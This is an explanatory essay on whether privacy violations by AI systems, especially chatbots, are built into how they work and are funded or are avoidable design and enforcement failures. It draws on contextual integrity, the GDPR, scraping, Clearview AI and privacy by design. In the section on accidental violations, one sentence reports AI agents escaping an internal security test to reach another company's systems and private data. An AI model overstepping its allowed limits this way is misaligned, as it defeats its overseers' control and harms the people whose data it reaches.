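# Are Privacy Violations Built into AI Systems, or Failures of Implementation?

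## What counts as a privacy violation in an AI system, and what "structural" means

Some critics of artificial intelligence (AI) argue that its privacy violations result from how the systems work and how their makers earn money. Others blame careless design, bad default settings and weak enforcement, and say companies could eliminate the violations and keep the product.

Much of the dispute concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn to produce text from enormous collections of writing. Personal information enters and leaves the chatbots at several points, and fixing a problem at one point often leaves the others unchanged.

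### One person's data, from web page to conclusion

Ines, an invented patient, had cancer ten years ago and wrote about it under her own name on a patients' forum. Information about her cancer can reach an AI company by three routes, which match the three types of data that *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) distinguishes. The company may copy the public forum along with much of the web. Ines may type the facts into a chatbot herself. Or the chatbot may fetch them while it works, such as from a mailbox she has connected to it.

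The company then trains the model on the collected text by adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts text with less error. The model mostly retains general patterns, such as how people tend to write about cancer, but it sometimes also retains a specific passage, which is called memorization. Memorization is more likely in larger models, and for passages that are unusual or occur many times in the data, according to experiments summarized in *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026). Getting the model to output a memorized passage word for word, or nearly so, is called extraction. Even if the model has memorized Ines's post, its parameters do not contain the post as a record that an engineer could look up, correct or delete.

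Now Ines opens the chatbot and asks whether a pain in her side might mean the cancer is back. Her question travels to the company's servers, the model computes an answer, and the company keeps a copy of both. How long it keeps them depends on the company and the settings. Mireshghallah and Li report that in September 2025 Anthropic, the maker of Claude, extended its retention period from 30 days to five years for consumers who did not opt out of training. The company may also train its next model on the stored conversation, in which case her words go through the training stage a second time.

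Many chatbots also have a memory feature, which differs from memorization. It stores notes outside the model ("had cancer, worried about recurrence"), and software adds them to later conversations. Ines can open the store and delete a note, but she can't do that with the parameters, as KC and colleagues point out. Either can also fail without the other. A model that had memorized nothing about her could still bring up the cancer at the wrong moment, because the notes contain it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) makes the same point about businesses that adapt models to their own documents, where a privacy guarantee for the parameters is not enough if the prompt logs, the cache or the memory layer remain exposed.

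Last, the system can make inferences, such as using a mention of yearly hospital appointments to deduce a serious illness that Ines never named. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) treats the difference between memorization and inference as fundamental. Memorization concerns text in the training data, whereas an inference can be about someone who was never in the data.

Researchers have studied these stages unevenly. Mireshghallah and Li reviewed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025 and found that 92% dealt with memorization or cryptographic protection of chats. Inference, leaks through agents (AI systems that take actions for a user) and the compiling of scattered public facts together accounted for less than 8%.

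### Secrecy, control, or the wrong setting

On one old view, a privacy violation occurs when other people learn what they should not know. The legal scholar Ruth Gavison's definition of privacy, "a limitation of others' access to an individual", is close to this. Another view is that a violation is a loss of control. Charles Fried, also a legal scholar, called privacy "the control we have over information about ourselves". In *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, Shmatikov presents both alongside contextual integrity, a newer account that many AI researchers have since adopted.

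*Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) proposes that information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which people share it. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) lists five things needed to describe a flow: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information, and the terms of the transfer (in confidence, with consent, for sale, or because the law requires it). A taxpayer who reports her income to the tax office loses no privacy, because that flow is appropriate, but a priest who passes on a confession violates the penitent's privacy.

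The three accounts differ on whether Ines has lost any privacy. On a strict secrecy view, she has lost some as soon as the company's servers hold her question about the pain. On the control view, she has lost none, because she chose to ask. On Nissenbaum's view, her privacy is intact as long as the question stays within the context of getting health advice, on terms she could expect.

Suppose the company then trains its next model on the conversation, under a default setting she never noticed. Someone who cares about control would call this the violation, while someone who cares about secrecy would see none until an employee reads the conversation or a stranger extracts it. Whether the training violates contextual integrity is less clear, because the company already had the words and has put them to a new use without sharing them with a new recipient. The computer scientist Anupam Datta urged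 Nissenbaum to add use as a parameter, and by 2019 Nissenbaum was "increasingly persuaded".

KC and colleagues construct a case in which only contextual integrity finds a clear fault. Suppose the user is Ines, whose country's law entitles her not to declare her past cancer to an insurer. She has switched on a chatbot's memory feature and talked to it about her fear of a relapse. Later she asks it to help with an insurance questionnaire. The draft answers never mention cancer, but they do mention regular hospital follow-ups and a "health-related" career break. She sends the form, and the insurer's software rates her as a higher risk. Nobody disclosed the diagnosis, and Ines turned on the feature and submitted the form herself, but something she told the chatbot when looking for support has raised the price of her insurance.

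KC and colleagues call such a harm compositional, meaning that each step is lawful on its own and necessary for the result, but the chain as a whole breaks the norms of the setting where it began. The case is a thought experiment, and one can object that Ines could have deleted the telling phrases. But she would have had to notice them, and she had gone to the chatbot for help with the form.

Contextual integrity is hard to apply to chatbots because few settled norms exist for them. Nissenbaum accepts that many new practices have no older one to compare them with. In such cases, one must weigh the interests of those affected, wider ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting. Health care, for instance, works badly if patients are afraid to tell doctors the truth. *Position* (2025), a critique of how language-model researchers apply contextual integrity, lists this evaluation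 among the tenets that proper use of the theory requires.

The choice between these accounts settles part of the dispute. If privacy is secrecy, every useful chatbot must violate it, since a chatbot has to receive a question to answer it. Nissenbaum rejects the secrecy account partly because it means people must always give up privacy for usefulness. If privacy is control, better consent and user settings can fix much of the problem, though they do little about information already in the model's parameters. If privacy is contextual integrity, the answer depends largely on whether a system can keep different contexts separate. Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026) argue in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* that general-purpose chatbots make this hard. Developers used to build a system for one application and could choose protections to suit it, but the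 same chatbot now corrects grammar and gives medical guidance.

### The legal terms

The law that comes up most often in these arguments is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Five of its ideas matter here.

- Personal data are "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". Ines's forum post qualifies, and a conclusion about her health can qualify too.
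- A company needs a legal basis for whatever it does with personal data. Consent is one. Another is legitimate interest, which allows necessary uses without consent unless people's rights outweigh them, and on which AI companies often rely for training, as Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, notes.
- Purpose limitation means that a company must collect data for specified purposes and may not go on to use them in a way incompatible with those purposes.
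- Data minimization means that it may process only the data it needs for the purpose.
- Erasure is a person's right to have a company delete data about her. It has exceptions, for example for freedom of expression and for legal claims, which the Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)* lists.

Purpose limitation is the closest of these to contextual integrity, but it is looser. In the insurance case, the chatbot company's declared purpose is "personalised assistance", which includes help with a form. A broad enough purpose also weakens data minimization, because more data counts as necessary.

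Parts of the GDPR may soon change. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the EU's member states agreed on a negotiating position in October 2026, which would add provisions on AI training to the GDPR and keep its current definition of personal data. The changes are not yet law, and Cornelißen expects the European Parliament to settle its own position in February 2027.

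### Four grades of violation

A privacy violation is structural if removing it would stop the system from doing its job or seriously impair it. It is an implementation failure if the company could remove it and the system would still work about as well. Many real cases fall between the two, so it is useful to sort violations into four grades: necessary to the system, seriously damaging to remove, profitable, and accidental.

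A privacy violation is necessary when the system's function requires it. Clearview AI, which identifies strangers from photographs, would have no product without the faces of people who never agreed to take part. Phone assistants that answer questions about whatever is on the screen are a milder case. They have to read the screen, including messages that other people sent in confidence. Signal, an encrypted messaging app, is restricting such assistants for this reason, its president Meredith Whittaker announced in November in *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy* (2026). However, the assistants may well not need to store what they read.

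A costly violation is one that a company could remove only by making the system worse, slower or more expensive. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can affect a trained model, often has one of these drawbacks. So do tools that protect a user's prompt before it reaches the chatbot company. Ganesh and colleagues argue that no single tool can combine strong protection, good answers, low cost, ease of use and suitability for every subject. Software that blanks out names is fast and leaves the answers intact, but an attacker can often work out the missing details from the rest of the text. All 11 publicly available tools they examined were built for general chatbot use. Among other remedies, they recommend deploying models for specific applications, which means giving up some of the generality that people like about chatbots.

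Profitable violations persist because they earn money. According to Mireshghallah and Li, in September 2025 OpenAI trained by default on the conversations of free users and ordinary subscribers but exempted enterprise customers, so ChatGPT can evidently answer questions without training on them. But if the conversations improve the next model, giving them up would reduce performance as well as revenue, and the violation is at least partly a costly one.

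Accidental violations are ones nobody intended. Public links exposed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, and Grok could have worked without this exposure. In another accident, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped the restrictions of an internal security test, got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and retrieved a small amount of private information. KC and colleagues report that OpenAI had safeguards on its public products but had not applied them to the test.

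People who call a violation "structural" may mean that it is necessary, costly or profitable, and they seldom specify which. Whittaker argued in 2024 that models cost so much to build and run that companies will inevitably try to pay for them by selling personal information, according to Axios' *Signal's Meredith Whittaker* (2024). That is a claim about profit, and another source of revenue would weaken it. Castro (2023), in *No, AI Is Not a Surveillance Technology*, had already replied to an earlier version of Whittaker's charge. Surveillance is not AI's primary purpose, Castro wrote, and many applications, such as generating computer code, have nothing to do with collecting personal data. That is a claim about necessity. Both can be true, since a model may need nobody's personal data to write code while the company that runs it sells what its users type. (Castro's example is also less clean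 than it looks, because the web text on which companies train their models contains personal information and even login details.)

KC and colleagues use "structural" in yet another sense. They find a "structural risk" in memory features that retrieve notes by similarity of topic alone. But they also describe a fix, which is to record the setting in which the user gave each note and check that setting before reusing the note. A risk with a known fix is structural only if the fix is hard to implement.

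It is better to ask in every case what the company would have to remove to end the violation, and what the system could no longer do without it. The answer depends on how one describes the system's job. A long memory is necessary by definition if the job is to be "an assistant that knows you", but optional if the job is to answer questions and help with forms. Companies have an interest in the first description, so it is fairer to judge by what people use the product for.

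In the insurance case, the company would have to stop the chatbot from carrying notes about illness into a conversation about insurance. The chatbot would still help Ines with the form. She would lose a little convenience, because a crude filter might also hide her medical history when she wants it for a hospital form. The violation therefore looks much more like an implementation failure than a structural one. The company's ability to read her conversations is a harder case. *Marlinspike says AI safety builds 'a machinery of mass surveillance'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moxie Marlinspike, who created Signal, now runs Confer, a chatbot whose conversations only the user can read. So a chatbot can work without its operator reading the chats, and the remaining question is how large the drawbacks are.

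## The case that AI depends on surveillance

The best-known argument that AI's privacy violations are structural comes from Meredith Whittaker. At a Bloomberg technology conference in June 2023, Whittaker called AI "a surveillance technology" and said that concerns about AI and concerns about privacy coincide completely, according to HOLO's *Venn Diagram of AI Concerns and Privacy Concerns a Circle* (2023). Pieced together from several talks, the reasoning is roughly this:

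1. Large AI models need enormous amounts of data and computing power.
2. The few companies with enough of both got them by tracking people in order to sell targeted advertising.
3. Companies and governments use what AI systems produce to watch people and sort them into categories.
4. AI therefore grows out of surveillance and also extends it.

The argument that AI depends on surveillance combines three claims that need different evidence. The technical claim is that nobody can build capable AI without collecting data about people who have not agreed to it. If so, privacy violations are unavoidable, or at least hard to remove. The economic claim is that AI companies rely on surveillance for their income, which would make the violations profitable. The political claim is that AI gives people who conduct surveillance more power over the people they watch, even if no data leak. That would make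 violations unavoidable in products designed for surveillance. In other products, whether violations occur would depend on who uses them and how.

### How advertising paid for AI

In a 2024 prize acceptance speech in Hamburg, excerpted by HOLO, Whittaker said that the "current AI craze is a result of a toxic surveillance business model". Whittaker traced this model to the 1990s, when the Clinton administration put no limits on what companies could collect about people online and endorsed advertising as the way to pay for the commercial internet. Advertisers want to reach the people most likely to buy, so companies that sold advertising had a reason to learn as much as they could about everyone. Over time, this gave a few platforms huge stores of data, the data centers to process them and the money to build more. In 2012, researchers showed that methods from the 1980s became much better at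 classifying images when they had far more data and computing power, both of which the platforms had. In Whittaker's view, even successful AI start-ups now depend on these platforms, because hardly anyone else can supply computing on that scale.

Shoshana Zuboff, a professor emerita at Harvard Business School, calls this kind of business "surveillance capitalism". Harvard Magazine's *Ending Surveillance Capitalism* (2024) applies the term to companies that have grown rich on the data people's phones give off all day, with no rules against collecting it. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), Zuboff explains how this differs from ordinary uses of data. A search engine has to read a query to answer it, and its maker can improve the results by recording which links people click. The same records also help predict what people will do next, and the company can sell advertisers the benefit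 of those predictions. Better predictions require more data from more parts of people's lives, so the company collects far more than the search engine needs.

Zuboff's account supports the claim that AI depends on surveillance economically, but weakens the claim that it does so technically. She argues that surveillance capitalism is a way of doing business, though companies like to present it as an unavoidable result of the technology. A search engine could discard the extra data and still answer queries.

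Whittaker's history also explains AI's funding better than its data. The researchers behind the 2012 result worked at the University of Toronto, used two graphics cards made for video games, and trained on photographs that other academics had gathered from the web. Today's language models need far more computing power, which the advertising companies were well placed to provide. But the models learn mainly from text, much of it copied from the open web, rather than from advertising profiles. The claim that AI's data come from surveillance therefore holds only if copying the web is itself surveillance.

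### Copying the web

Scraping is the automated copying of web pages. In *The Great Scrape* (2025), the legal scholars Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argue that scraping personal data violates nearly all the principles behind modern privacy law. These principles date back to 1973 and include purpose limitation, data minimization and openness about how organizations use people's data.

When Ines wrote about her cancer, she chose to share it with the readers of a patients' forum. A company that scrapes her post does not tell her, so she has no chance to agree or refuse. It keeps the post for purposes that nobody mentioned when she wrote it, and it collects everything else it can reach rather than the minimum. If the forum gave its data to a business partner, many laws would require a contract to protect the data, but the scraper signs nothing. If Ines deletes her post from the forum, the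 company still has its copies.

Defenders of scraping usually point out that posts like Ines's are public. Solove and Hartzog reply that people rely on obscurity. Anyone could read Ines's post, but few will, and she does not expect anyone to combine it with everything else she has ever written. In a 1989 case about criminal records, the US Supreme Court saw "a vast difference" between papers scattered across courthouses and a computerized summary in one place. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has objected that scraping only automates what a visitor could do by hand. Solove and Hartzog consider the automation decisive, because no company could afford to compile billions of photographs by hand.

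Solove and Hartzog conclude that scraping is a form of surveillance, which they define, following the sociologist David Lyon, as "focused, systematic and routine attention to personal details" for purposes such as influence or management. This definition fits some scrapers better than others. A company building a face database wants to be able to identify Ines in particular, while a company training a language model wants examples of how people write about cancer, and another patient's post would do about as well. Solove and Hartzog say, plausibly, that AI companies need human information in context, but a company can need text by and about people without needing to know about any one of them. The language-model company could remove Ines's name and lose very little, although the remaining details might still identify her.

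Solove and Hartzog nevertheless oppose a total ban on scraping. Search engines, journalists and researchers all scrape, and a ban would favor the big platforms, which already hold enormous amounts of their users' data. They also don't want to rely on consent, because websites would get people to click "accept" and then sell the data, and those people would have no say in the deals. Solove and Hartzog would allow mass scraping of personal data only where it serves the public interest, with safeguards. On their account, society could stop the violation, but would lose much of what makes the web useful.

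### Privacy techniques that allow more collection

One response is to keep using the data but protect it with encryption. In *You Still See Me*, Yew, Qin and Venkatasubramanian (2024) argue that such techniques can increase surveillance even when they work as intended.

One case is a 2018 deal in which Mastercard sold Google customer data so that Google could find out how its online advertisements affected purchases in physical shops. Google knew who had seen an advertisement and Mastercard knew who had bought something, but exchanging customer lists directly would have exposed personal data and given away something valuable. Private set intersection solves this problem by letting two parties find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest.

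A common design works as follows. Suppose both lists contain Ines's email address, x.

1. Each company converts the address into the same number, h(x), using a public formula.
2. Google raises the number to a secret power a, and Mastercard raises it to a secret power b. They use a kind of arithmetic in which nobody can feasibly undo this step.
3. The companies swap results, and each raises the other's numbers to its own secret power. Google's entry for Ines becomes h(x)ᵃᵇ and Mastercard's becomes h(x)ᵇᵃ, which is the same number.
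4. The companies shuffle the lists and count the matches. A further layer of encryption can add up what the matched customers spent.

Google then learns, for example, that 30,000 people who saw an advertisement later bought something and how much they spent in total, but not whether Ines was one of them. A Google spokesperson said the company's method kept both sides from seeing each other's personally identifiable information.

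Yew and colleagues argue that the technique makes more surveillance possible because encryption removed the security and commercial worries that had kept the two sets of records apart. Encryption may also remove a legal obstacle, since privacy laws mostly regulate identifiable data and each company can say that it never saw the other's. Federated learning, which trains a model on people's own devices, raises a similar problem, because the company can say that it never collected the data. Private set intersection protects privacy well if privacy means secrecy, but the deal is much harder to defend if privacy means contextual integrity, because what Ines buys at a pharmacy now helps Google sell advertising.

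How serious this is depends on what the calculation produces. Yew and colleagues write that platforms can learn what someone buys in person, when, and for how much. A total does not reveal any individual's purchases. Their claim would be true if the companies used the matches to build a joint record for each person and trained a model on those records. Private set intersection can support that too. If the calculation produces only totals, the complaint is that better measurement makes advertising more profitable and so rewards the tracking behind it.

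The same family of techniques can also serve the public. Since 2013, employers in Boston have used it to pool wage data and measure pay gaps by race and gender without showing anyone their payrolls. They chose to contribute the data and knew in advance what it would be used to calculate. Yew and colleagues accept such uses and attribute the problem to the law rather than the mathematics. They suggest building systems that allow only calculations specified beforehand, and giving companies duties toward everyone a system affects, including people whose data it never held. According to the political claim, then, a company can fix every leak without ending the surveillance.

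### Clearview AI

Clearview AI is the strongest candidate for an AI system that cannot work without violating privacy. Its software copies photographs from social media and other public websites and converts each face into a "facial vector", a set of numbers that describes the face's geometry. A customer uploads a picture of a stranger and gets back other pictures of the same person, with links to the pages where they appeared. Judge Hamilton notes in *In re Clearview AI* (2026) that those pages can reveal the person's name, relationships, politics and religion. The database holds more than 60 billion images, according to the National Law Review.

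Courts and Clearview itself have described the collection as essential to the business. On December 4, 2026, the Alberta Court of Appeal ruled that Clearview had broken the province's privacy law. The company had not operated in Canada since 2020, but the court found that it had set up its business so that it could not avoid collecting Albertans' images (Mach, 2026, *Alberta Court of Appeal rules Clearview AI breached privacy law*). In a British case, Clearview argues that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). Clearview lets people in some US states opt out, but they have to know that the database exists, and the software has to recognize a face to leave it out.

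Whether the violation is necessary still depends on what the tool is meant to do. A tool for identifying anyone needs pictures of nearly everyone. Police could identify some suspects by searching a smaller collection, such as photographs of people they have arrested, but they would miss others. A US district court noted that Clearview's database has helped solve crimes and clear people who had been wrongly accused.

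Regulators have had little success in stopping Clearview. France, Italy and Greece each fined it €20 million in 2022, as Solove and Hartzog recount, and the Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024. The UK regulator fined it £7.5 million and ordered it to delete data about people in the UK. A tribunal overturned both because Clearview served only foreign law enforcement, but a higher tribunal sided with the regulator in 2025. Clearview appealed, and *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal on territorial scope* (Crane, 2026) reports that the Court of Appeal scheduled a hearing for the week of October 19, 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the campaign group Privacy International argues that working for foreign police does not exempt a company. Vlačihová, in *60 miliard tváří*, calls the company a test of whether Europe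 can enforce the GDPR and says the test is going badly.

A 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union bars Clearview from giving private parties access to the database except in compliance with Illinois's biometric privacy law. Its customers are now government agencies and their contractors. A separate class action covers everyone in the United States whose face is or was in the database. According to a mediator, Clearview could not pay even tens of millions of dollars, so the lawyers negotiated a payment equivalent to a 23% stake in the company, worth about $51.75 million at its January 2024 valuation. The deal put no new limits on what Clearview does. Two class members objected, through the advocacy group Public Citizen, that it in effect made people endorse the activity they were suing over, because they would receive more if Clearview grew.

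A federal appeals court threw out the approval of the settlement in July 2026 because nobody had negotiated on behalf of people in most states outside Illinois, who were to get one share each while Illinois residents got ten. The court did not object in principle to paying people with a stake in the company or to leaving its practices alone. Hamilton wrote that Clearview was unlikely to accept a settlement that required it to give up its business model, and that the objectors had not identified any statute that its current practices clearly violate. The case has gone back to the lower court. Clearview's product may therefore be a structural violation by the standards of contextual integrity and of several countries' laws, while much of what it does remains lawful in most of the United States.

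### From today's companies to AI as such

Clearview shows that some AI products require surveillance, but not that AI in general does, because most AI systems do not need to identify strangers. Extending the technical claim to language models would require showing that they need data about identifiable people who have not consented to its use, and that licensed, volunteered or artificial data could not replace that data. Theorems suggesting that some kinds of learning require memorizing individual examples may help, but they concern what a model retains, not how a company obtained it.

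In the Hamburg speech, Whittaker described "AI" as a marketing term and called for smaller models, built from data that people create for the purpose. So Whittaker believes that AI is possible without surveillance, and does not defend the strongest form of the technical claim. If smaller models are less capable, the privacy violations are still avoidable, but how much capability people would have to give up to avoid them remains a question.

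The economic claim also has a gap, because even if advertising paid for the first large models, the next ones may not need it. A company that got rich by tracking people could stop tracking them and keep its data centers. Whittaker would have to show that subscriptions, business customers and public money cannot cover the cost of AI, or that companies will exploit personal data whatever else they earn. The second seems more likely, since data that improve a product are valuable to a company however it makes money. But a law that binds all competitors could remove much of the incentive to exploit personal data, which suggests that these privacy violations are profitable rather than necessary.

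The political claim has more direct evidence. In 2023 Whittaker pointed out that most people are subjects of AI rather than its users, since organizations often apply it to them without their knowledge. Yew and colleagues cite an analysis which found that the vast majority of computer-vision research concerned extracting data about human bodies and movements. Cushing and Masnick's Techdirt coverage describes a leaked document on the tools available to US immigration officers, including facial recognition apps and phone location data.

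All this shows that surveillance is a major use of AI, but not that AI depends on it. Image recognition, for example, is also used to find tumors. The strongest reply is that the capabilities of general-purpose models are hard to separate, since a model that can summarize a user's letters can also summarize letters the police have intercepted. A company that controls access to its model can still refuse such customers, and a legislature can forbid such use, without making the model worse at anything else. But neither can reliably prevent such use once anyone can download the model.

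## The case that violations are avoidable failures

The opposing view is that AI companies violate people's privacy through decisions they could have made differently. Engineers choose what data a system collects, which settings are on by default, and when the system deletes that data. Supporters of this view include defenders of the technology industry and some of its regulators, but they disagree about how much needs fixing.

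### The Center for Data Innovation's reply

The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, published Castro's reply to Whittaker in 2023. Much of it concerns the phrase "surveillance technology". The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) applies the phrase to any electronic device, hardware or software that can collect, process or share information linked to a particular person or group. Castro objects that this covers digital cameras, laptops, routers and televisions. The ACLU advises lawmakers to leave out some products that fit the definition, such as printers and email systems. Castro thinks the ACLU has merely listed the technologies that privacy activists oppose.

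Castro classifies a technology by its primary purpose, so wiretaps count as surveillance technology but binoculars don't, even though spies find them useful. His examples of AI that doesn't count include systems that predict whether a drug will be toxic or when a factory machine will need repair.

The objection to the ACLU's definition is fair, but Whittaker's argument does not depend on it. Her economic premise is about who can afford to build AI. Web Summit's marie, in *Why big tech’s surveillance business model needs to stop*, quotes Whittaker as calling AI "the product of significantly concentrated resources" in the hands of large companies. Castro answers in one sentence that uses such as generating code involve no personal data, but this does not address who paid for the products. Castro also praises the big companies' investments in AI, citing Meta, which lets anyone use its Llama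 models for free. Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising, so the example supports Whittaker's historical account.

Castro comes closer to addressing the economic premise by claiming that consumers value free online services much more than the data they share. If so, the business model is a good deal for them. But Ines never agreed to a deal with the company that copied her forum post. People who think a service is worth their data might still prefer the same service without the collection, which is possible if the violations are avoidable.

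The center belongs to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), which describes itself as independent and nonpartisan. ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia among donors of more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year. Anyone can check Castro's point about definitions, so the funding is no reason to reject it. It may matter more that Castro says so little about how companies like these make their money.

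### AI that needs nobody's personal data

Some of the most successful AI systems need no personal information, either in training or in use. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. It learned mainly from structures that laboratories had measured and placed in a public database. GraphCast, a weather model from the same company, learned from 39 years of global records of temperature, wind, pressure and humidity. It forecasts up to ten days ahead from the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago.

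These examples show that AI does not inherently depend on surveillance, but they don't refute the economic claim, because Google's advertising business helped pay for both.

They also carry over to chatbots only in part. People expect a chatbot to know who wrote a novel or who leads a country, and under the GDPR such facts about living people are personal data. Users also bring their own personal data, as Ines did when she asked about the pain in her side, so a general-purpose chatbot that handled no personal data would be a poor one. But a model does not have to know about Ines in order to know about prime ministers. How much personal data a system needs depends on its job, and the basic method of machine learning does little to determine the amount. VaultGemma, a language model that Google trained with differential privacy, is a closer comparison for a chatbot, as are phone keyboards whose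 word predictions come from similarly trained models.

### Privacy by design

Many engineers and regulators who consider violations avoidable rely on privacy by design, an idea Ann Cavoukian developed in the 1990s and later promoted as Ontario's privacy commissioner. *Privacy by Design* (Cavoukian, 2009) sets out seven principles. An organization should prevent violations before they happen, make privacy the default setting, build it into the system, keep the system fully functional, protect data from collection to deletion, let outsiders verify what it does, and put users' interests first.

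The principle of full functionality matters most to this dispute. Cavoukian calls the choice between privacy and other goals a "false dichotomy" and promises a "win-win". If designers could always achieve both, no violation would be structural. But Cavoukian offers this as a goal, without evidence that designers can always reach it, and Clearview could not reach it.

Designers also have to know what they are protecting. Deirdre Mulligan and Jennifer King studied complaints about Facebook's News Feed, which in 2006 began showing people their friends' activity automatically. In their summary in Future of Privacy Forum's *Privacy Papers for Policy Makers* (2012), they conclude that the usual idea of privacy as individual control explained little of what upset users. They argue that designers must find out what privacy means in a setting before they can build it in. That is hard to do for a chatbot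 that people use in nearly every setting.

The European Union turned privacy by design into a legal duty in Article 25 of the GDPR. Companies must build in measures that put principles such as data minimization into practice, both when they plan a system and while they run it. By default, they may process only the personal data "necessary for each specific purpose". The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, explains the duty in EDPB's *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2020). An engineer working on Ines's chatbot would have four kinds of default to set:

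- **Amount of data.** The engineer must consider the type and detail of the data as well as the volume. If the name of a city is enough to suggest a clinic, the chatbot should not collect an exact location.
- **Extent of processing.** A company that needs data for one purpose may not do whatever it likes with them. In EDPB's *Data protection by design & by default* (2026), a business that uses someone's location to show the nearest store may not also use it for personalized advertising unless the person opts in. Similarly, answering Ines's question does not require training on it.
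- **Storage period.** The company must be able to justify how long it keeps the data, and its software should then delete or anonymize them automatically.
- **Access.** Only staff who need the data should see them, and the company may not open them to the public at large unless the person takes some action. A "share" button that also lets search engines find the conversation, as happened with Grok, is hard to square with this.

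The duty also covers older systems and software from other suppliers. A company that builds its product on someone else's model must switch off any functions that have no legal basis. It may choose the cheaper of two effective measures, but the EDPB does not accept cost as a reason for failing to adopt any.

Companies have some room here because they choose the purpose. DIGITALEUROPE (2020), a trade association for technology companies, argued in comments on a draft of the guidelines that companies may switch on by default anything "reasonably necessary" for a product, and should not have to offer a "lower-grade, stripped-back version". The final guidelines allow only "strictly necessary" processing by default. The association's argument assumes that some protective defaults make products worse, which fits poorly with Cavoukian's win-win. If so, removing those violations involves a trade-off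 with product quality, although a trade association's word is weak evidence of that.

### Incentives and weak enforcement

Ira Rubinstein, a legal scholar, and Nathan Good, who runs a design research firm, studied ten privacy incidents at Google and Facebook. They compared what the companies had done with established principles of privacy engineering and interface design. In the Future of Privacy Forum collection, they conclude that all ten incidents "might have been avoided". They attribute the failures mainly to business concerns, which often overshadowed privacy, rather than to a lack of design guidelines.

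Rubinstein told the journalist Mathew Schwartz (2012) that half the incidents involved a delay in releasing privacy features, which suggests that the companies knew, or soon worked out, what they needed to do. Companies may also fear that they will be able to collect less data if privacy features work too well. Good added that people use controls that make sense to them. In a study of Berkeley students, many let some iPhone apps see their location and refused others.

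Rubinstein and Good admit that their analysis of the ten incidents is "somewhat speculative", and a better design is easier to see after a scandal. Their analysis also predates large language models, so it can't show whether developers could prevent memorization. But its explanation fits later cases. In September 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Google €403 million for processing location data unlawfully and unfairly. The Irish Times' *Irish data protection watchdog fines Google €403m over GDPR breaches* (2026) reports that users may not have known Google was using their location to "influence them with ads". Google could have asked users first and its maps would still have worked, but it would probably have had less data for selling advertising.

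The case also shows how slow enforcement can be. The conduct lasted from May 2018 to February 2020, according to Duball's *Ireland's DPC fines Google 403M euros to close 2020 location data inquiry*, so the fine came more than six years after the conduct ended. Under rules explained on the Data Protection Commission's *Decisions* page, Google does not have to pay until a court confirms the fine, and an appeal would suspend collection. The Irish regulator has fined companies about €4.5 billion and received barely €20 million, less than half a percent, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). Companies may still have to pay much of the rest.

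Most cases never lead to a fine. noyb's *Data Protection Day* (2025) calculates that between 2018 and 2023, only 1.3% of the cases before the EU's privacy regulators ended in one. Suppose a company earns an amount b from a violation, and a regulator will fine it an amount F with probability p. The fine is a deterrent only if

p × F > b.

If p were 1.3%, the fine would have to be about 77 times what the company earned. This overstates the problem, because some complaints have no merit and a company as prominent as Google probably faces a higher risk. Delay would raise the required fine, because a company can use the money while it waits.

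Observers disagree about why enforcement is weak. In *Europe’s Digital Rules Need an Independent Enforcer*, Zenner and Koomen (2026) blame fragmented authorities, political pressure and a shortage of resources almost everywhere. noyb, a campaign group that brings many of the complaints, doubts that money is the main problem. The Dutch regulator's budget grew by 62% in four years without a significant increase in fines. In noyb's survey of data protection professionals, 67.4% said a fine against their own company would push its leaders toward compliance, and 61.5% said even a fine against another organization would have an influence. These are opinions, but from people who work on compliance.

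### Restrict the business or fix the product

People on both sides can accept all this. Whittaker blames a business model, and Rubinstein and Good blame business concerns that override privacy. Either way, the violations are profitable, and the companies could run the same service without them.

Rubinstein and Good recommend clearer guidance on design, help in balancing privacy against business interests, and oversight, while Whittaker wants to end the surveillance business model. For Google's location data, the first approach would mean asking users before using their location for advertising, and the second would mean banning such advertising. If Google only has to ask, it still has a reason to word the question so that people say yes. A ban removes that reason, but it also takes the choice away from people who would have agreed, and they may lose a free service.

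A strict rule about defaults can achieve much of what a ban would. In 2021, Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. The apps still worked, but Meta's finance chief estimated that the change would cost the company about $10 billion in 2022.

### Safeguards that nobody adopts

Critics who consider the violations structural can fairly reply to all these proposals that a safeguard shows little about what is feasible if it works in a research paper but no company adopts it. The paper may leave out slower answers, extra staff, confused users or the features a company would have to drop. Cavoukian promised companies a "sustainable competitive advantage" from privacy by design. If the advantage were real, more of them should have pursued it by now. Yet according to a paper on the website of Spain's data protection agency,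 the AEPD, protective defaults had not been standard in products or a regular principle of software design.

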